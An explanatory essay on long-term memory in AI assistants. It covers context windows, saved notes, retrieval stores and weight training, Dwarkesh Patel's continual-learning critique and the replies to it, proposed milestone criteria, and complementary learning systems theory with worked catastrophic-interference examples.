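# Long-Term Memory in AI Assistants: What Has Been Built and What Would Count as a Milestone

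## Where an AI assistant can keep information

Long-term memory in an AI assistant is the ability to keep information from one conversation and use it in later ones. Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. Since 2024, their makers have added features that carry notes about a user from one conversation to the next, and have greatly increased the amount of text a model can take in at once. Skeptics argue that an assistant with good notes still does not learn from experience.

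A capability milestone is an observable result showing that AI systems can do something they could not do before. A memory milestone would show that they have the kind of long-term memory the skeptics find missing. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy about as deeply as industrialization did. People who estimate when it will arrive cannot observe the arrival yet, so they name milestones in advance and can adjust their estimates according to whether those results appear.

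### Tokens and weights

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rule of thumb of about four characters of English, or three-quarters of a word, per token. Anthropic's *Glossary* gives 3.5 characters for the Claude models. By these estimates, the sentence "I am allergic to peanuts" is six or seven tokens.

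The model contains numbers called weights, many billions of them in large models. Given a sequence of tokens, the model uses the weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of these tokens, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process until the reply is complete.

Training sets the values of the weights. In the main phase, pretraining, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and compare its prediction at each position with the token that really follows. The penalty is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token, so it is about 0.7 if p was 0.5 and about 4.6 if p was 0.01. An optimization procedure then shifts the weights slightly to lower the average penalty. Afterwards, developers train the model further on sample answers and on people's rankings of its answers, which turns a text predictor into an assistant.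 Lin (2026) stresses in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that this later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge.

After training, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model. If a million users mentioned a peanut allergy today, none of the weights would change. The weights contain general knowledge compressed from the training text, such as that peanut allergies can be dangerous and that satay sauce contains peanuts, but not the fact that a particular user has the allergy.

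There are exceptions in research. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave an openly available model with 27 billion weights access to those weights and to its graded answers on mathematics problems. An edit the model devised raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had not seen. The edit changed the model's ability but did not record anything a user had said. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues, 2026) reports that makers of the assistants people use overwhelmingly leave the weights frozen and rely on text.

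### The context window

A model can draw only on its weights and the text in its context window. The window is the most text the model can take into account at once, including the reply it is writing, according to Anthropic's *Context windows*. It holds a million tokens on Anthropic's current models and 200,000 on some older ones. A million tokens is roughly 650,000 to 750,000 English words, which is longer than *War and Peace*.

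The software around the model makes a conversation feel continuous to the user. The interface through which other programs reach Claude is "stateless" by default, as Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains, so the program has to send the whole conversation with every request. When the user types a tenth message, the model also receives the nine earlier messages and its own nine replies. A developer can write those replies by hand, and the model will continue from them because it has no other record of what it produced. Anthropic is testing an option to store the conversation on its side so that programs don't have to resend it, but it deletes a stored conversation within an hour of its last use.

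A model can learn a good deal from what is in its context window. If a user pastes in three recipes that she has rewritten in her own clipped style and asks for a fourth, the model will usually match the style, although nobody has trained it on her recipes. Researchers call this in-context learning, which means improvement that comes from material in the context window, with no change to the weights. It lasts only as long as the material stays there. *Language Models Need Sleep* (2026) counts this as a form of continual learning, meaning learning from a stream of experience without losing what came earlier, but points out that whatever a model acquires this way disappears at the end of the session. A larger window postpones the problem without removing it. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a larger window gives the model more room to work in but no storage that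 lasts from one session to the next.

The company may well have kept a copy of the text that "disappears." Chat products store old conversations, and a user can reopen last week's and continue it because the software sends the old text to the model again. Lin describes two opposite mistakes. Some people think the assistant learns from every chat, and others take "stateless" to mean that nothing carries over. The word correctly describes the weights during use, but the product around them can save whatever its makers decide to save.

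### One sentence in three places

Suppose a user tells an assistant on Monday, "I am allergic to peanuts," and asks for a Thai dinner recipe. For the rest of that conversation, the assistant receives that sentence with each request, so it can leave peanuts out of the recipe. On Thursday the user opens a new conversation and asks what to pack for a long hike. If the context window holds only that question, the assistant may well suggest trail mix with peanuts.

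Lin and the survey *AI Meets Brain* (2025) both divide a model's memory into weights, context window and external storage. A new conversation on Thursday starts with a new context window, so a sentence from Monday can only have survived in the weights or in external storage. External storage that the software loads into the window in full works quite differently from storage it searches first, so together with the weights there are three places to keep information between conversations.

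The simplest place to keep information is a saved note. On Monday the software writes "User is allergic to peanuts" to a file, and on Thursday it pastes the file into the context window ahead of the question. The model then has the fact exactly as if the user had typed it again. The memory features in ChatGPT and its competitors depend heavily on notes like this. The user may be able to read, correct or delete the note, but it takes up room in every conversation, even when it is irrelevant. Over some years the file grows long, and the software or the user has to decide what to cut.

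A retrieval store is a database outside the model from which software copies selected passages into the context window. Because only a few passages enter the window at a time, the store can keep years of conversation without cutting any of it. The most common kind, according to *A Survey of Agent Memory in the Second Half* (2026), is a vector database. Software turns each stored passage into a list of numbers, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When the user asks a question, the software converts it in the same way and copies the passages with the closest numbers into the window. This search can miss information the assistant needs. A question about packing for a hike resembles old remarks about boots and weather more than a remark about a peanut allergy, so the search may return the boots and leave out the allergy. The survey lists unreliable retrieval among the weaknesses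 of external memory, along with the extra time it takes.

The last place an assistant can keep information is the model's weights. A model trained on a fact in a single wording may be able to repeat that wording but still fail to answer a question that approaches the fact differently. Dennis and colleagues therefore train on many versions of each fact. A language model extracts facts from the day's conversations and, for each one, writes 20 short imaginary exchanges that the user might have in future. For the peanut allergy, one might be about satay and another about a birthday cake. Overnight, software trains a small set of additional weights on these exchanges and leaves the original weights unchanged, a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). On Thursday, the context window contains nothing about peanuts, but the assistant's answer should still avoid them.

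The method does put facts into weights. Dennis and colleagues tested it on ten simulated software projects, using a fairly small model of 7 billion weights. The trained model correctly answered 80.4% of questions about earlier conversations with nothing from those conversations in its window, against 11.8% for the same model without the training. They estimated the cost at about $5 per user per night on rented hardware. They advocate the approach, and they did not measure whether the model lost general ability. Such a loss is a risk because training a network on new material alone can destroy old knowledge, an effect known as catastrophic interference.

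*Towards Life Span Cognitive Systems* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) compares the options by how much space they need. Full transcripts take space proportional to the amount of past experience n (counted in tokens, for instance), written O(n), whether the software pastes them in whole or searches them. Summaries that merge old entries and drop some of them can grow more slowly than n, written o(n). Training the experience into the existing weights takes no extra space, but it is less exact, since a model cannot reproduce all of its training text. It also gives users less control, because they can delete a line from a file, whereas removing one fact from the weights may damage the model's performance elsewhere. Wang and colleagues conclude that no single option is enough for a system meant to handle years of experience. They propose a combined design, which they describe as a conjecture.

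Monday's sentence might also reach the weights of a later model, because a company can keep its conversation logs and, where its policies allow, use them in training. This probably would not help the hiker. One remark among trillions of tokens has little effect on a model, and even if the later model had learned the remark, nothing would link the allergy to this user.

### Kinds of human memory

Much of the vocabulary in this debate comes from psychology. Working memory holds a small amount of information for immediate use, as when someone keeps a phone number in mind while dialing it. Sridhar, Khamaj and Asthana (2023), in *Cognitive neuroscience perspective on memory*, divide long-term memory into declarative memory, which a person can consciously recall, and non-declarative memory, which includes skills and habits.

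Declarative memory covers events and facts. Episodic memory is memory of events one has lived through, including when and where they happened, such as the evening in a restaurant when a satay skewer caused hives. Semantic memory is knowledge that doesn't depend on remembering how one learned it, such as that Paris is the capital of France. It includes general knowledge about oneself, as *Mathematical modeling of human memory* notes, so "I am allergic to peanuts" is a semantic memory even for someone who has forgotten the hives. Procedural memory is knowing how to do something, which is hard to put into words. *Memory and Self* gives the examples of riding a bicycle, driving a car and playing the piano.

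These terms fit machines only loosely. Anthropic calls the context window a "working memory", though a million tokens is a long way from a phone number. Dennis and colleagues sort what their system extracts into procedural, semantic and episodic memories, and one of their procedural samples is the lesson that the programming language Python has no function called hmac.new. A psychologist would more likely call that semantic, since it is a statement one can recite. (It is also wrong. Python does have the function, and training would put this mistake into the weights as readily as a truth.)

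People with anterograde amnesia cannot form new long-term memories after an injury or illness, but they keep memories from before it. A man with the condition may describe his wedding and follow a conversation, yet introduce himself to the same nurse every morning. The most famous patient was Henry Molaison, known in the scientific literature as H.M. In 1953, surgeons treated his severe epilepsy by removing the hippocampus and neighboring tissue on both sides of his brain. According to *Memory in Psychiatric Disorders*, he could still recall earlier events but could not form new episodic or semantic memories. *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M* reports that he could retain new information for about 30 seconds.

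*Language Models Need Sleep* compares language models to people with this condition. Pretraining corresponds to the patient's life before the operation, and the context window corresponds to the 30 seconds. Nothing passes from the window into the weights. Saved notes help an assistant in roughly the way a notebook helps such a patient.

Unlike a model with frozen weights, though, H.M. could improve at a task he did not remember practicing. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he had no memory of having done the task before. Many researchers took this as proof that skill and knowledge depend on separate systems in the brain. *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* disputes that reading, because H.M. received spoken instructions every time and used them, but the improvement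 itself is not in dispute. A model given the same instructions each morning, with frozen weights and none of the previous days' work in its context window, would on average do no better on the third day than on the first.

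## The argument that long-term memory is missing

The most widely read statement of the skeptics' case is *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner* (2025), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. It explains why he pushed back his estimate of when we will have artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast, to make automatic transcripts readable and pick out clips to post. He also sometimes wrote essays with a model, passage by passage. He rated the results five out of ten, which he found impressive, but he complained that the tools stayed at five while his human editors kept getting better.

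The models did improve within a session. When Patel rewrote a bad paragraph and showed the model his version, its suggestions for the next paragraph became good. By the next session, the model had lost its feel for his style. He had similar trouble with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which condenses a long session into a summary to free room in the context window. Afterward, it often undid an optimization that he and the agent had worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it.

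Patel compares this with teaching the saxophone by written notes. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that the teacher sent each student away at the first mistake and wrote instructions for the next one, who had never played either. Patel thinks no instructions would ever be good enough. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), he goes further, arguing that even if an infinite line of students added to the notes, none of them would play well on the first try.

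His argument comes down to four steps:

1. Human workers are valuable largely because they improve on the job.
2. Today's models do not improve that way.
3. Notes and long prompts do not substitute for such improvement.
4. So models will not replace most workers until this changes.

Patel estimated that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared, even though models would have taken over many separate tasks.

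### The value of learning on the job

Patel's evidence about workers comes mostly from his own editors, who noticed for themselves what the audience liked and what excited him, without anyone designing exercises for them. He thinks this kind of learning does more to make people useful than raw intelligence does. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whose reply Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, objects that people often count fast learning on the job as part of intelligence, so the two disagree mainly about what the word "intelligence" covers.

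Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, makes a more substantial objection, that human improvement is expensive. Many employees earn their firm nothing for years. He passes on an estimate from one of the Claude models, which he finds reasonable, that people spend one hour learning for every two hours working and do a little less than half of that learning on the job. An estimate from a chatbot is weak evidence, and if anything it supports Patel, because it makes learning at work a large part of working life. But the objection does weaken Patel's comparison of editors who had years of training with tools that had received a hundred hours of one person's tinkering.

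The premise also fits some jobs better than others. An editor who knows the boss's taste is much more useful than a new editor, but a temp who checks forms against a fixed list is nearly as useful in the first week as in the tenth.

### Whether today's models improve

Patel is largely right about the assistants people can buy. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, points out that these assistants' weights stay frozen even when a user praises an answer.

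Developers can train a model for a job beforehand by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behavior more likely. Patel doesn't count this as learning on the job, because someone has to build a scored exercise for each part of the work. Greenblatt thinks the difference is smaller than it looks. His best guess is that people at work also notice when something goes well or badly and adjust, so a model could train on feedback from colleagues and on its own judgments of its work. Models judge their own work less reliably than people do and learn less from each example, but he considers both differences of degree, and both are shrinking.

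Greenblatt adds that some further training on examples, mixed with a little reinforcement learning, would probably fix Patel's podcast tools, though he ran no experiment to test this. He thinks nobody has yet turned such training into an easy-to-use product. If he is right, Patel's premise describes what companies sell rather than what their models could do.

The experiment by Fan and colleagues, in which a model edited its own weights, also suggests that the barrier is not permanent. They gave models broken versions of themselves to repair, and larger models performed better after the repair. But success was easy to check in this test and in their other one, which used mathematics problems with correct answers. Patel's editors, by contrast, had to learn from his reactions and from an audience that mostly gives no feedback.

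### Notes and long prompts as substitutes

The saxophone comparison is persuasive partly because playing is a physical skill that is hard to put into words, whereas much office work already consists of words. Patel accepts this for software engineering but expects summaries to fail in most other fields.

Mowshowitz doubts even the saxophone claim. A user can give a model hundreds of thousands of tokens and write programs for it to use. The user can also restart it from the same state as often as necessary, which no music teacher can do with a child. For the essay problem, he suggests loading a set of edited examples at the start of each session. Patel's own account supports this, because if the model learned his style from a few rewritten paragraphs in one session, it should be able to learn it from the same paragraphs in the next. For the lost optimization, Mowshowitz would write the reason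 into the program as a comment, as human programmers do, though he had not checked that this works.

*When Memories Get Good* turns such fixes into a general scheme. In *When Memories Get Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, a model that has finished a task writes two kinds of text for its successors. Short notes go into every later context window, and longer documentation stays on disk until a model needs it. To show how much room there is, the essay uses invented figures:

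- The context window holds a million tokens, and half of it stays free for the current task.
- The model does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes after each.
- The notes fill their half of the window after 500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days.

By then the developer may have released a better model, which could inherit the notes and compress them. The essay concedes that the scheme doesn't yet work very well. To write a useful note, a model has to guess what a fresh copy of itself would not know and how that copy would react to the note. The essay proposes training this skill by scoring how well fresh copies perform with the notes, but it reports no experiment. It also concedes that notes give the model information without making it more intelligent, and that any gain in intelligence has to wait for the next release.

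*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares rewriting a model's instructions with training its weights. The researchers gave Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion weights, three unrelated subjects in turn: using software tools, company finance and biology. GEPA leaves the weights unchanged and repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, keeping the versions that score best. It raised performance on the finance questions by almost 40%, but lost nearly all of that gain after the biology stage. SDFT trains the weights while keeping the model close to its own earlier answers, and it was the only method that finished at or above its starting score in all three subjects.

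That is evidence against using a single set of instructions more than against notes in general. A worker would start a new page for biology, and software with separate instructions for each subject would presumably have kept the finance gains too.

Storing lessons as text worked poorly on a task with few clear facts to write down. The same model had to predict from a company's annual report whether its share price would rise over the next 30 days, learning from one year of reports at a time. ACE, a method that keeps a growing playbook of lessons, fitted past years better but failed on later ones. SDFT raised accuracy on later years from near 50% to about 62%, though share prices are so noisy that the exact figure is not very reliable.

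A playbook did help a larger model, with 32 billion weights, do office tasks in Gmail. Each task was a chain of linked steps, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. The model completed 46.5% of three-step chains with an ACE playbook and 32.4% without one, but its success rate on ten-step chains was close to zero either way. The models in these tests are small, and stronger ones may well write and use notes better. Patel's premise therefore looks too strong as a general rule, but nobody has shown that notes can replace the months of experience he has in mind.

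In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, rejects the standard Patel uses. He thinks the wish to make language models more like people holds the technology back. He compares the industry to aircraft builders who have stopped trying to build a bird and are trying to get from the Wright brothers' airplane to the Boeing 737 as fast as they can. He says that language models reason, though not as humans do, and that they will also learn continually in a different way from humans. He expects larger systems that use context better to achieve this without a special breakthrough.

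Lambert is right that the mechanism need not be human. But people judge an airplane by whether it gets them where they want to go, and they can similarly judge a worker's learning by whether the work improves with experience. Lambert also quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who asked Patel how adapting to a new task differs from learning on the fly. Patel's essay contains a fair answer, which is that the model adapted to his style but had lost that adaptation by the next session.

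### What follows for jobs

If models cannot learn on the job, an employer cannot replace an experienced editor one-for-one with a model, but might reorganize the work instead. Mowshowitz expects firms to build around what models can do, and thinks even models that never improved past their mid-2025 level would be transformational. Lambert adds that helping workers may be a better aim than replacing them.

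Patel also doubts that transformative AI will come within a few years, because AI lacks continual learning. He gives even odds that AI will learn white-collar work as easily as a person by 2032. His doubt further assumes that AI can transform the economy only by replacing workers one for one, but tractors transformed farming without learning a farmhand's job. Andrew Lampinen (2026) similarly argues in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* that a mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a language model does, but the model can still find something new in it.

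Patel does have a good reason to watch for this ability in particular. Copies of a model working in different jobs could pool what they learn, which people cannot do, so one system would in effect be learning every job at once.

### Forgetting a user, learning a job and learning for life

People who say AI lacks memory may mean that an assistant forgets facts about its user, that it cannot learn a job, or that it cannot keep learning indefinitely. Evidence about one of these claims often does little to support or refute the others.

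Forgetting facts about a user is the easiest memory problem to fix, because the facts can be saved in a note. Transformer points out that such a note does not help the assistant learn from its mistakes.

Patel has in mind an AI that learns a job. He imagines hiring an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences, channel and audience as deeply as a human editor would. A feature that remembers his name and favorite font would still leave the editor far short of that.

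Continual learning, which Lampinen defines as the ability to keep improving throughout a system's existence, is harder still. Obstacles include catastrophic interference and loss of plasticity, in which old training makes a network worse at learning anything new. Lampinen thinks both problems affect large pretrained models much less than the small networks of earlier research, and that large models are now weakest at using what they already know to learn the next thing faster. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that a system with human-level learning would also have to collect its own training data from new experience and work out what problem it was solving. An AI editor that mastered the job in six months but never improved again would meet Patel's standard but not Liu's.

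*A Definition of AGI* gave current models a score of zero for long-term memory storage. Christian Henning responds in *Continual Learning* that storing experiences is different from learning from them, so better storage alone doesn't produce learning. A home robot that cannot remember which plants it watered last week has a storage problem, which a database would solve. If the robot already had every skill it needed, good storage might be all it lacked. To learn from its experience, it would have to do more, such as work out from months of watering how to care for a plant it had never seen.

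Henning also requires that the system refine its "internal representations", which would rule out written notes by definition. Patel and Lambert disagree with each other on this point, so a milestone should depend only on what the system can do after its experience that it could not do before.

### Six demands on a memory milestone

Suppose Nadia starts work in March as an order coordinator at a firm that imports furniture for hotels and restaurants. Patel's complaints imply six demands that an AI system would have to meet to learn the same job. These overlap with the functions that Wang and colleagues want in a system meant to run for years, which should filter out redundant detail, merge new experience with old, resolve conflicts between them, and retain and recall the result.

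Durability means the system can still use information at least four weeks after receiving it, with other work in between and nobody repeating it. Four weeks is arbitrary, but it excludes information that survives only because a conversation is still open. In her first week, Nadia hears that a hotel accepts deliveries only before seven in the morning. She passes if she books a 6:30 slot for it in April. Booking the right slot that same afternoon, with the hotel's email open, is a near miss.

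Patel's editors noticed things that nobody had pointed out. Similarly, the system must keep useful information without being told to remember it. For example, Nadia sees the owner rewrite three of her emails that opened with an apology, and she begins her later emails differently. If the owner has to say "remember, never open with an apology", her obeying does not quite meet the requirement. Many saved notes are created this way, after a user asks for them.

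Consolidation turns new records of experience into stable knowledge connected with what the system already knows. One can test it by removing the original records and asking a question that no single record would be enough to answer. Suppose a supplier delivers late in March, April and May. Nadia passes the test if she realizes that each delay followed a public holiday in the supplier's country and warns a client before the next holiday, without looking at the old orders. She narrowly fails if she can give the date of every late delivery but has never connected them. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* finds the same gap in current AI systems, where nothing learned in the context window reaches the weights.

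A large stock of knowledge is useful only if the right piece comes up at the right time. Selective recall means bringing back the item that matters now, unprompted if need be, and leaving the rest alone. When a beach bar orders steel chairs, Nadia remembers that a seaside hotel returned the same model because it rusted, and she mentions this although nobody has asked about rust. She would fall short of selective recall if she remembered it only when a colleague asked whether the chairs rust, or if she warned every customer about rust, including a restaurant far from the sea. Models make the second mistake too. *When Memories Get Good* found that Kimi K2.5 kept working a saved note about apples into conversations where it didn't belong.

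To revise an outdated fact, the system has to adopt the new fact, correct whatever depended on the old one, and leave everything else unchanged. In June, the firm moves its warehouse from Leeds to Hull. Nadia passes if she uses the new address, recalculates delivery times and keeps quoting the same furniture prices. She fails if she gives the Hull address but still promises delivery times calculated from Leeds, because she hasn't corrected what depended on the old address.

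*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* measures part of this demand. The researchers updated the 8-billion-weight model with facts that had changed in Wikipedia between November 2025 and February 2026, then tested it on those facts and on facts that had stayed the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, GEPA scored 0.24 on the changed facts, the best result of any method, but its score on the unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. SDFT, which had done best on the three subjects, fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 on the unchanged facts. Of the methods that train the weights, only a form of reinforcement learning improved on the changed facts without a matching loss on the unchanged ones. A method can therefore be good at preserving skills and bad at revising facts, so a milestone has to include tests of both.

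Integration into skill is the change by which past experience makes a system better at later, different tasks, beyond the ability to restate that experience. Its measure is the gain:

gain = score with past experience kept − score of the same system starting fresh

The tasks have to differ from those the system has already experienced, or it could copy an old answer. In September, Nadia handles the firm's first order from a school, with new products and new safety rules. She makes fewer mistakes than she would have made in March because she has learned where orders usually go wrong. She would fall just short of this standard if she could write an excellent handbook about her first six months but handled the school's order no better than she would have on her first day.

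If an AI system's weights are frozen, all of its improvement has to come from stored text. Patel expects that improvement to level off far below what a person achieves in six months, while Lambert expects it to keep growing as the models get better.

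## Why brains use two learning systems, and what that implies for machines

Nadia remembered a hotel's delivery hours weeks after hearing them once, and over six months she got better at handling new kinds of orders. According to complementary learning systems theory, people use different parts of the brain for these two things, because a single network that learned fast enough to keep one remark would damage what it already knew. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995), in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*, based the theory on studies of brain damage and experiments with small artificial neural networks. Those networks learned in the same basic way as today's language models, through small changes to weights that reduce an error, so much of the argument carries over to AI assistants.

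### What H.M. lost and kept

H.M.'s operation removed much of his hippocampus, a small curved structure deep in each side of the brain. It left most of the neocortex, the folded outer layer where the theory places general knowledge and skill. H.M. could no longer form new memories of events. He had also lost memories from the weeks and months before the operation, while older ones seemed intact. McClelland and colleagues report that in some severe cases of similar damage, the loss reaches back 15 years or more and is worst for recent events. A memory apparently depends on the hippocampus for a while and can then last without it.

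Over time, a memory can become independent of the hippocampus, a process called consolidation. In one experiment, researchers gave rats electric shocks in a chamber and later damaged the hippocampus. Rats that had surgery within 24 hours showed no sign of remembering the chamber, while rats that had it later remembered much better. This result contradicts another explanation for why losing the hippocampus hurts recent memories most, which is that the brain stores two copies of every event from the start and the one in the hippocampus fades faster. If no memory changed after it was stored, an animal without a hippocampus would never remember an older event better than a recent one.

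People with damage like H.M.'s can still learn some things slowly, and mirror drawing is only one example. After studying strings of letters that follow hidden rules, they can judge as well as anyone else whether a new string follows the same rules. They can even learn facts after enough repetition. But they can't learn an arbitrary pair of words, such as "locomotive" and "dishtowel", from one or two exposures.

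### Storing events and replaying them

In the theory, each experience slightly changes the connections between neurons in the neocortex. One such change is too small to store a memory of the event, but changes from many similar experiences add up to general knowledge or a skill. The brain stores this knowledge in the same connections it uses for everyday processing, much as a language model's knowledge is stored in the weights it uses to compute the next token.

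The hippocampus makes large changes quickly and stores a compressed version of the event. It keeps similar events apart by using very few neurons for each. Most of this separating happens in a part of the hippocampus called the dentate gyrus. *What Learning Systems do Intelligent Agents Need?* (Kumaran, Hassabis and McClelland, 2016), which updates the theory, reports that only about 0.5% to 1% of neurons there are active at once. If two events each activate a random 1% of the neurons, on average only 1% of the neurons active in one event are also active in the other, so storing the second event barely disturbs the memory of the first.

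A fragment of a stored event can bring back the rest. Kumaran and colleagues give the example of someone who meets a lion at a watering hole. Seeing the watering hole again should remind them of the lion, and it would be dangerous to need several more encounters before learning to stay away. But the hippocampus could not handle all of memory alone, because its capacity is limited and, by keeping similar events apart, it discards much of what they have in common.

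Consolidation requires stored events to reach the neocortex, and replay seems to be how they get there. Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton recorded 50 to 100 neurons at a time in the hippocampus of rats exploring a new place. Neurons that fired together during the exploration also fired together while the rats slept afterward, but not while they slept beforehand. In 1995 there was little direct evidence that these replays affected the neocortex. Later experiments found coordinated activity in the hippocampus and neocortex, and showed that disrupting the bursts of activity that carry replay impaired consolidation in rats. Replay runs about 20 times faster than the original experience, so the brain can repeat one event many times in a single sleep.

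Repetition also changes what a person remembers. McClelland and colleagues imagine someone who watched Neil Armstrong step onto the moon while at a grandfather's 70th birthday party. The memory comes back many times, in different settings, and usually without the party. The neocortex gradually learns what these replays have in common, so decades later the person can quote Armstrong but may not remember where they heard him.

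### Why one fast learner fails

It would seem simpler to write each event directly into the neocortex. A network with only two weights is enough to show what goes wrong. The network has to predict whether an animal flies, answering 1 for yes and 0 for no. Its input x₁ is 1 if the animal is a bird, and x₂ is 1 if it has large wings. The output is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

After each example with correct answer t, training changes each weight by

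Δwᵢ = ε(t − y)xᵢ

Here t − y is the error and ε is the learning rate, which scales each weight change. A weight changes only if its input is active.

Suppose both weights start at 0 and ε is 0.5. The first animal is a gull, with input (1,1) and correct answer 1. The network outputs 0, so the error is 1 and both weights rise by 0.5. The network now outputs 1 for the gull, which is correct.

The network next trains on a penguin, with input (1,0) and correct answer 0. It outputs 0.5, so w₁ falls to 0.25, then to 0.125 on the next repetition, and so on toward 0. The other weight stays at 0.5 because its input is inactive. With weights (0, 0.5), the network gets the penguin right, but its answer for the gull has dropped from 1 to 0.5. Training on the penguin alone changed the gull's answer because both birds use w₁.

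Now suppose training alternates between the two birds, starting again from (0.5, 0.5). Training on the penguin moves the weights to (0.25, 0.5). The gull's output is then 0.75, and correcting it moves the weights to (0.375, 0.625). Each pair of updates reduces w₁ by a quarter, so after ten pairs the weights are about (0.03, 0.97), and they keep approaching (0, 1).

| Training | Final weights | Gull (correct: 1) | Penguin (correct: 0) |
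|---|---|---|---|
| Gull alone | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| Gull, then penguin alone | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Gull and penguin in turn | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

Weights of (0, 1) mean that flight depends on large wings and not on being a bird. The network would therefore answer correctly for a bat, with input (0, 1), although it never trained on one. Mixing old and new examples, which McClelland and colleagues call interleaved learning, preserved the correct answer for the gull and produced a rule that also covers the bat. But the network still needed a gull to train on after the penguin was introduced. If it no longer encounters gulls, another memory has to supply those examples.

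Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen demonstrated the same failure in larger networks in 1989 and named it catastrophic interference. They trained a network on sums involving the number one and then on sums involving two, after which it could no longer solve the first set, as French (1999) recounts in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*. They also used a network to repeat an experiment in which people had learned a list of word pairs, such as locomotive–dishtowel, and then a second list that gave the same first words new partners, such as locomotive–banana. People who had mastered the second list could still recall more than half of the first. The network lost almost all of the first list before it got any of the second right.

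Word pairs are arbitrary, so McClelland and colleagues also tested structured knowledge. They trained a network with 500 passes through a set of facts about plants and animals, including robins, canaries, salmon and oaks. The network came to represent similar things in similar ways. The researchers then mixed a single new fact, that a sparrow is a bird, in with the old ones. The network learned it and also correctly output that a sparrow can fly.

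Then they taught it that a penguin is a bird that swims and cannot fly. When they trained on the penguin alone, the network learned about it quickly but began to treat other animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimmers that couldn't fly. When they mixed the penguin in with the old facts, learning took much longer but caused very little interference.

Giving each animal its own weights would avoid the problem. Learning about penguins would then not change what the network knows about gulls, but knowledge about robins would no longer help with sparrows either, because a network can apply what it learns about one animal to another only through weights they share. This is why the theory assigns the two jobs to different systems.

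Small steps also help the slow system when no old knowledge is at risk. Suppose a supplier delivers on time four times out of five, at random, and a learner estimates that rate with a single weight, w. After each delivery, w changes by ε(x − w), where x is 1 if the delivery was on time and 0 if it was late. With ε = 1, the estimate is always 0 or 1, depending on the last delivery. With ε = 0.1, it typically stays within about 0.09 of the true rate of 0.8. With ε = 0.01, it typically stays within about 0.03, but takes a few hundred deliveries to get that close.

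Large steps can also overshoot. With ε = 1.5 in the earlier example, the network's answers for the gull would go from 0 to 3, then −3, then 9, and never settle.

The networks in these demonstrations were tiny. The problem may be much milder in large pretrained models, as Lampinen argues, but the test on changed Wikipedia facts showed that they still have it.

### When the slow system learns fast

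An experiment by Tse and colleagues (2007) challenged the claim that the neocortex must learn slowly. As Kumaran and colleagues describe it, rats received a flavor, such as banana, in a start box and had to find the place in an arena where that flavor predicted food. The rats took several weeks to learn six flavor-place pairs, but could then learn two new pairs from a single exposure to each. When the researchers removed the hippocampus two days later, the rats still remembered the new pairs. Rats that knew one arena learned more slowly in an unfamiliar one.

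Psychologists call an organized body of knowledge like the rats' map of the arena a schema. McClelland (2013) tested how a schema affects learning in the same kind of animal network he and his colleagues had used for the penguin. The network quickly learned about a new bird that could fly, without damage to old knowledge. It still needed slow, interleaved training to learn about a new bird that swam and couldn't fly. The learning rate was the same in both cases, but the weights changed more for the bird that fitted the schema. The two-weight network is an extreme case because, after interleaved training, it already gives the right answer for a bat and would need no further training to learn about bats.

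According to the revised theory, therefore, how fast the neocortex learns depends on what it has already learned. This matters for language models because pretraining gives them a vast amount of knowledge, and much of what a user tells them should fit it. But the rats still needed a hippocampus to learn the new pairs. Some researchers reported that people with extensive damage to the hippocampus could quickly learn new names for objects if they inferred the names themselves, but others have had difficulty reproducing the result.

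Kumaran and colleagues also expand the role of replay to include giving some experiences more weight than others. A child who has met many friendly dogs and one vicious one would learn little from the vicious dog if every experience counted equally. Replaying the frightening encounter more often gives it more influence on the neocortex. They suggest that this mechanism could go wrong and might contribute to post-traumatic stress disorder.

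Deep Q-Network, an early program that learned to play Atari video games, used replay. It stored its recent moves with their results and trained on random selections from them while it continued to play. Without this store, its performance fell to at most about 30% of its previous level. Replaying surprising moves more often improved performance further. However, the program learned only games, and each game gave it a score.

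### Memories that may never leave

In 1997, Lynn Nadel and Morris Moscovitch proposed multiple trace theory as an alternative to the classical account, in which memories start in the hippocampus and eventually move to the neocortex. Their theory holds that the most detailed parts of a remembered episode stay in the hippocampus permanently, while the neocortex stores more general knowledge. On this view, a person who lost the hippocampus might still know that there had been a party for a grandfather but would be unable to relive it.

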